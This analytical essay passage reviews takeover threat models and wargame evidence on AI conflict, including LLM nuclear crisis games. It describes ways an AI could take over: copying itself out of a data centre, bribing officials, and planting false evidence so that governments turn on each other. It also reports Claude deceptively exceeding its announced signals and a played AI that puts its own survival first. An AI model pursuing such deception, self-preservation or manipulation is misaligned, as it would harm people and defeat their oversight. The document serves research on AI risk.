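Finally, the contest has no fixed rules. An AI could invent a weapon or persuade someone to change the law, and the more capable side is more likely to find such moves. People start with an advantage because they wrote the existing rules. Before any contest starts, they can ban a kind of system or require every data centre to have an off switch.

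The absence of turns may matter most. Kasparov had to wait a day while the World decided, but a real attacker doesn't wait. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI tries to disable all rivals before the next one can defend itself. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far behind the second AI is. Suppose, taking their figures as days, that an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 15 days behind. The second AI is ready after 18 days, and the model gives the first less than a 1% chance of winning. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, the first AI almost certainly wins.

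The model is about AIs fighting each other, and it assumes that the first AI seeks power and knows it is ahead. The same inequality applies to human defenders, whose defence time includes voting and negotiating. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, at least in cyberspace and when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. A defender with enough time and money to fix all 100 is safe. This favours whoever starts early, and people can start before there is an attacker.

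## Exercises built to resemble the real contest

Some officials are already rehearsing their response to such an attacker. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI emergency.

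A tabletop exercise has roles and an umpire, usually called the facilitator, but few fixed rules. One player might be the president of the United States and another the head of an AI company. The umpire describes a situation, the players discuss it and say what they want to do, and the umpire decides what happens. Players can therefore try things the designers never thought of, such as nationalising a company or cutting an undersea cable. They can also negotiate, lie and change sides. But whether an action works depends mostly on the umpire's judgement.

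### When a person plays the AI

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also drew the lessons from the conquistadors. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. The project has run a related four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players each time. Players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy. AI 2027 drew on more than a dozen of these sessions, so neither the sessions nor the forecast is independent evidence for the other.

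In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in one session. Other people played the American president, the president's chief of staff and the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. Dice determined the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it had to put its own survival first whenever that conflicted with the good of humanity. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would have come up with better plans.

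According to the AI Futures Project, most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The project doesn't report how often the superintelligence fails to follow human intentions, so we can't work out a takeover rate.

Two later variants had opposite endings, according to someone who played in both. In one, an American government very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners like Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the Americans, which is the reverse of balancing. In the other variant, the worried government was China's, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the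 United States, which had more computing power and was ahead in the race.

Two games are a small sample, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Still, the games suggest that the chance of humans uniting in time (*u* in the first section) may depend less on how many governments are worried than on whether the strongest one is.

Intelligence Rising is another exercise about an AI race, with players leading states and AI companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Futures*, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. The facilitators also made the rulings in those games, so some of the patterns they noticed may come from their own decisions.

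### What the umpire's beliefs decide

Suppose the AI player announces a plan to take over in three steps: copy itself out of the company's data centre, earn money online and bribe a general. If the umpire gives each step an 80% chance, the whole plan succeeds about 51% of the time. If the umpire gives each step a 50% chance, it succeeds 12.5% of the time. The same plan by the same players is about four times as likely to succeed under the first umpire. If the dice make the AI hostile in only half of the games, it takes over in about 26% of games under the first umpire and 6% under the second. Running more sessions with either umpire would measure that umpire's opinion more precisely, but would not show whether the opinion is right.

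In the notation of the first section, the players help determine *u*, but the umpire sets *a* and *b*, the AI's chances against divided and united humans.

The two variants show how much this can matter. The AIs gained influence early by advising everyone important and exploiting their disagreements. The player who described the games wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. Playing the games can't settle this, because the players are pretending to be persuaded.

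Another problem is that a human plays the AI. That person can't find the moves a more capable AI would find, so they can only describe what the AI achieves and let an umpire decide whether it worked. If someone rated 1100 at chess played Stockfish's side that way, we would learn nothing about Stockfish. In a real chess game, the engine has to find the move and the opponent has to answer it. Chess and poker therefore measure skill properly, but in settings very unlike the real world. Tabletop exercises include presidents, companies and alliances, and can show how people divide or cooperate under pressure, but they can't measure what superior ability would achieve.

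### Whom to blame

RAND, an American research organisation, scripts the AI's actions so that no one has to imitate a superintelligence. Its researchers have run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's Rich Girven says the goal is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They first heard that a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had started taking over factories.

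The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they would want to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They didn't think they could do both.

Some invented numbers show how an AI could use this. Suppose cooperating with China is worth 10 if an AI is responsible and −5 if China is, while confronting China is worth −10 and 5. If *p* is the probability that an AI is responsible, cooperating is better when

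10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −10*p* + 5(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is above one third. The AI would not need to convince anybody of its innocence. It would only have to plant enough false evidence to make China seem more than two-thirds likely to be guilty, and two potential allies would turn on each other.

This somewhat supports claim C, that humans will not unite in time. The players also found steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. A government that had prepared these steps could act before it knew who was to blame.

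But nobody in the exercise played China, so the Americans could recommend cooperation without finding out whether China would agree or what it would want in return. They also learned from the script who the culprit was, which might be the hardest thing to establish in a real crisis. The exercise therefore gives us some idea of what one government might want to do, but very little evidence about whether two governments would manage to cooperate.

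*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report on another scenario, describes six runs in which the players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within a year. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. The players all represented the same country and had the same briefing, but they were afraid of different things. Those most afraid of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those more afraid for humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

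### Language models as national leaders

Replacing the people with language models solves one of these problems, because the AI then has to find its own moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and its opponent could not tell it was an accident.

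According to the summary in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear attack was threatened in 76%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) adds that a model deliberately launched a full strategic attack only once, and that accidents caused a couple more. When one side used a tactical weapon, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of thirty, that involved giving ground.

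The models performed very differently in scenarios with a deadline than in those without one. The counts below follow from the win rates and head-to-head results Payne reports, and leave out three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Won overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
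| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 was usually passive when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned that they could safely go further than it would. With a deadline, it sometimes surprised them with a devastating nuclear attack. This resembles the danger of a known last turn in Chupilkin's games. The samples are small, though. If deadlines made no difference, contrasts at least as large as GPT-5.2's and Claude's would each still turn up about 6% of the time.

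Claude's method in the games without deadlines is more worrying for anyone who hopes to judge an AI by its record. While the stakes were low, its actions almost always matched its signals. Once the conflict grew more serious, it regularly did more than it had announced, and its opponents were slow to notice. Nobody told Claude to play this way, whereas Kramár and colleagues had to design their patient cheat.

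The games had only two players, with no third party to recruit or unite with, so they provide no direct evidence about claims C and D. They also don't measure the models' skill against people, because every leader was an AI.

### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie blame what the models were trained on. Writers on nuclear strategy have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

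League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of the goal a game gives them. Their AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and the crisis passed with nothing worse than nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, but the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

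League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs can't settle the question. If nuclear war had broken out in all three runs of one version and in none of three runs of another, a split that clean would arise by chance one time in ten. With five runs of each, it would arise less than 1% of the time.

League and Dawson's design also differed from Payne's in letting models write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. To separate the effect of the menu from that of a set goal, researchers could test menus and free moves, each with and without a set goal. Using the same models throughout would keep their training constant.

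The answer matters for takeover arguments, which usually assume an AI that pursues a goal of its own very hard. Such an AI would be more like Red in the third version than in the first. If goals make models escalate, then a model's restraint in a game without a goal is weak evidence of how it would behave once it had something to win. A few sentences of instruction also changed how often agents won in *Cooperate to Compete*. If the training texts cause the escalation instead, developers might be able to reduce it by adding better examples of compromise.

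### The agent that did not look at France

In the computer game Civilization VI, each player builds a civilisation over hundreds of turns. There are six ways to win, including conquest, science, religion and culture, so players have to watch every rival for several kinds of threat. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes how a developer of AI for governments connected four leading language models to the game through 76 software tools.

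In one game the agent had the best trade network on the map, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city for about a hundred turns. By the time the agent noticed, it could not stop this peacefully, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France still won, by a route the agent wasn't trying to block.

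The developer attributes such failures to what he calls the sensorium effect. A person looking at the screen sees the map, the moving armies and the warnings all at once, but the agent saw only what it requested. Its overview of the game was four lines of text with no map, and it learned of an enemy next to its city only if it asked for a list of units. In another game, the agent built a strong scientific programme while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

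This is weak evidence against claim A, that a more capable agent outplays opponents who act separately. The agent planned well but lost to a threat it wasn't watching, which may be a fault of its connection to the game more than of the model. Researchers could test this by sending it a summary of every rival's progress each turn and checking whether it still missed the threat. If the summary fixed the problem, other people could add it in an afternoon.

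The game may be more informative about the human side. The agent was the leading power, and it overlooked a rival's slow, peaceful growth until it was too late for a moderate response. Governments could make the same mistake with an AI company that grew this way, although they have many more people watching different things.

### Before such games inform policy

Military organisations have begun using language models in wargames to explore the consequences of real decisions. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much room for creativity the players and umpires had. They expect models to surpass human experts at strategic planning eventually, and argue that the models' influence over large decisions calls for more research on whether they are safe and whether people can understand their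 reasoning.

One way to meet that concern would be to require a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use) and have an outside auditor check it. The auditor of a model that advises on crises might reword a scenario without changing the facts and see whether the advice stayed the same. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models escalated suddenly and unpredictably and their answers changed with the wording or the country involved. Its tests therefore repeat each scenario, shuffle the answer options and frame the same events in different ways.

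Exposing a failure takes much less evidence than showing that it is rare. The Civilization agent had to overlook France only once to show that such an agent can miss a slow threat. But a model that made a disastrous choice in 5% of games would still get through 21 games without making one about a third of the time. We would need 59 games in a row without such a choice to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%.

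Who plays also affects whether results carry over. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and more easily swayed by the scenario's framing. Those models are now old, but the comparison shows why people shouldn't assume that a model playing a president will do what a president would.

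Whether exercises for people also need experienced players depends on the question. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts. Junior analysts made up nine of the twelve players in one group, while another consisted entirely of officials. Both groups spent their time on who was responsible and how to shut down vulnerable systems, so those concerns probably don't depend on seniority. Experience should matter more for questions such as how quickly agencies could carry out a shutdown, or what a president would accept. All these players also knew that nobody would really die. League and Dawson warn that games lead people to act more readily than they would in reality, which could make both war and cooperation look more likely than they are.

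Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace people in such games. Human players are forgetful, hold grudges and want to survive, and professional designers usually care more about how players reach decisions than about who wins. This is a good reason not to let a model play a government, but it is also a reason to let one play the AI, since a person in that role would bring human traits that an AI may not have.

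The closest example is *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played their own countries and had to make decisions as an alliance against ChatGPT. The humans were therefore a real coalition with differing national interests. But the organisers told ChatGPT to play Russia and to weigh the Russian state's priorities and institutions, so even in this exercise the AI represented a human government.
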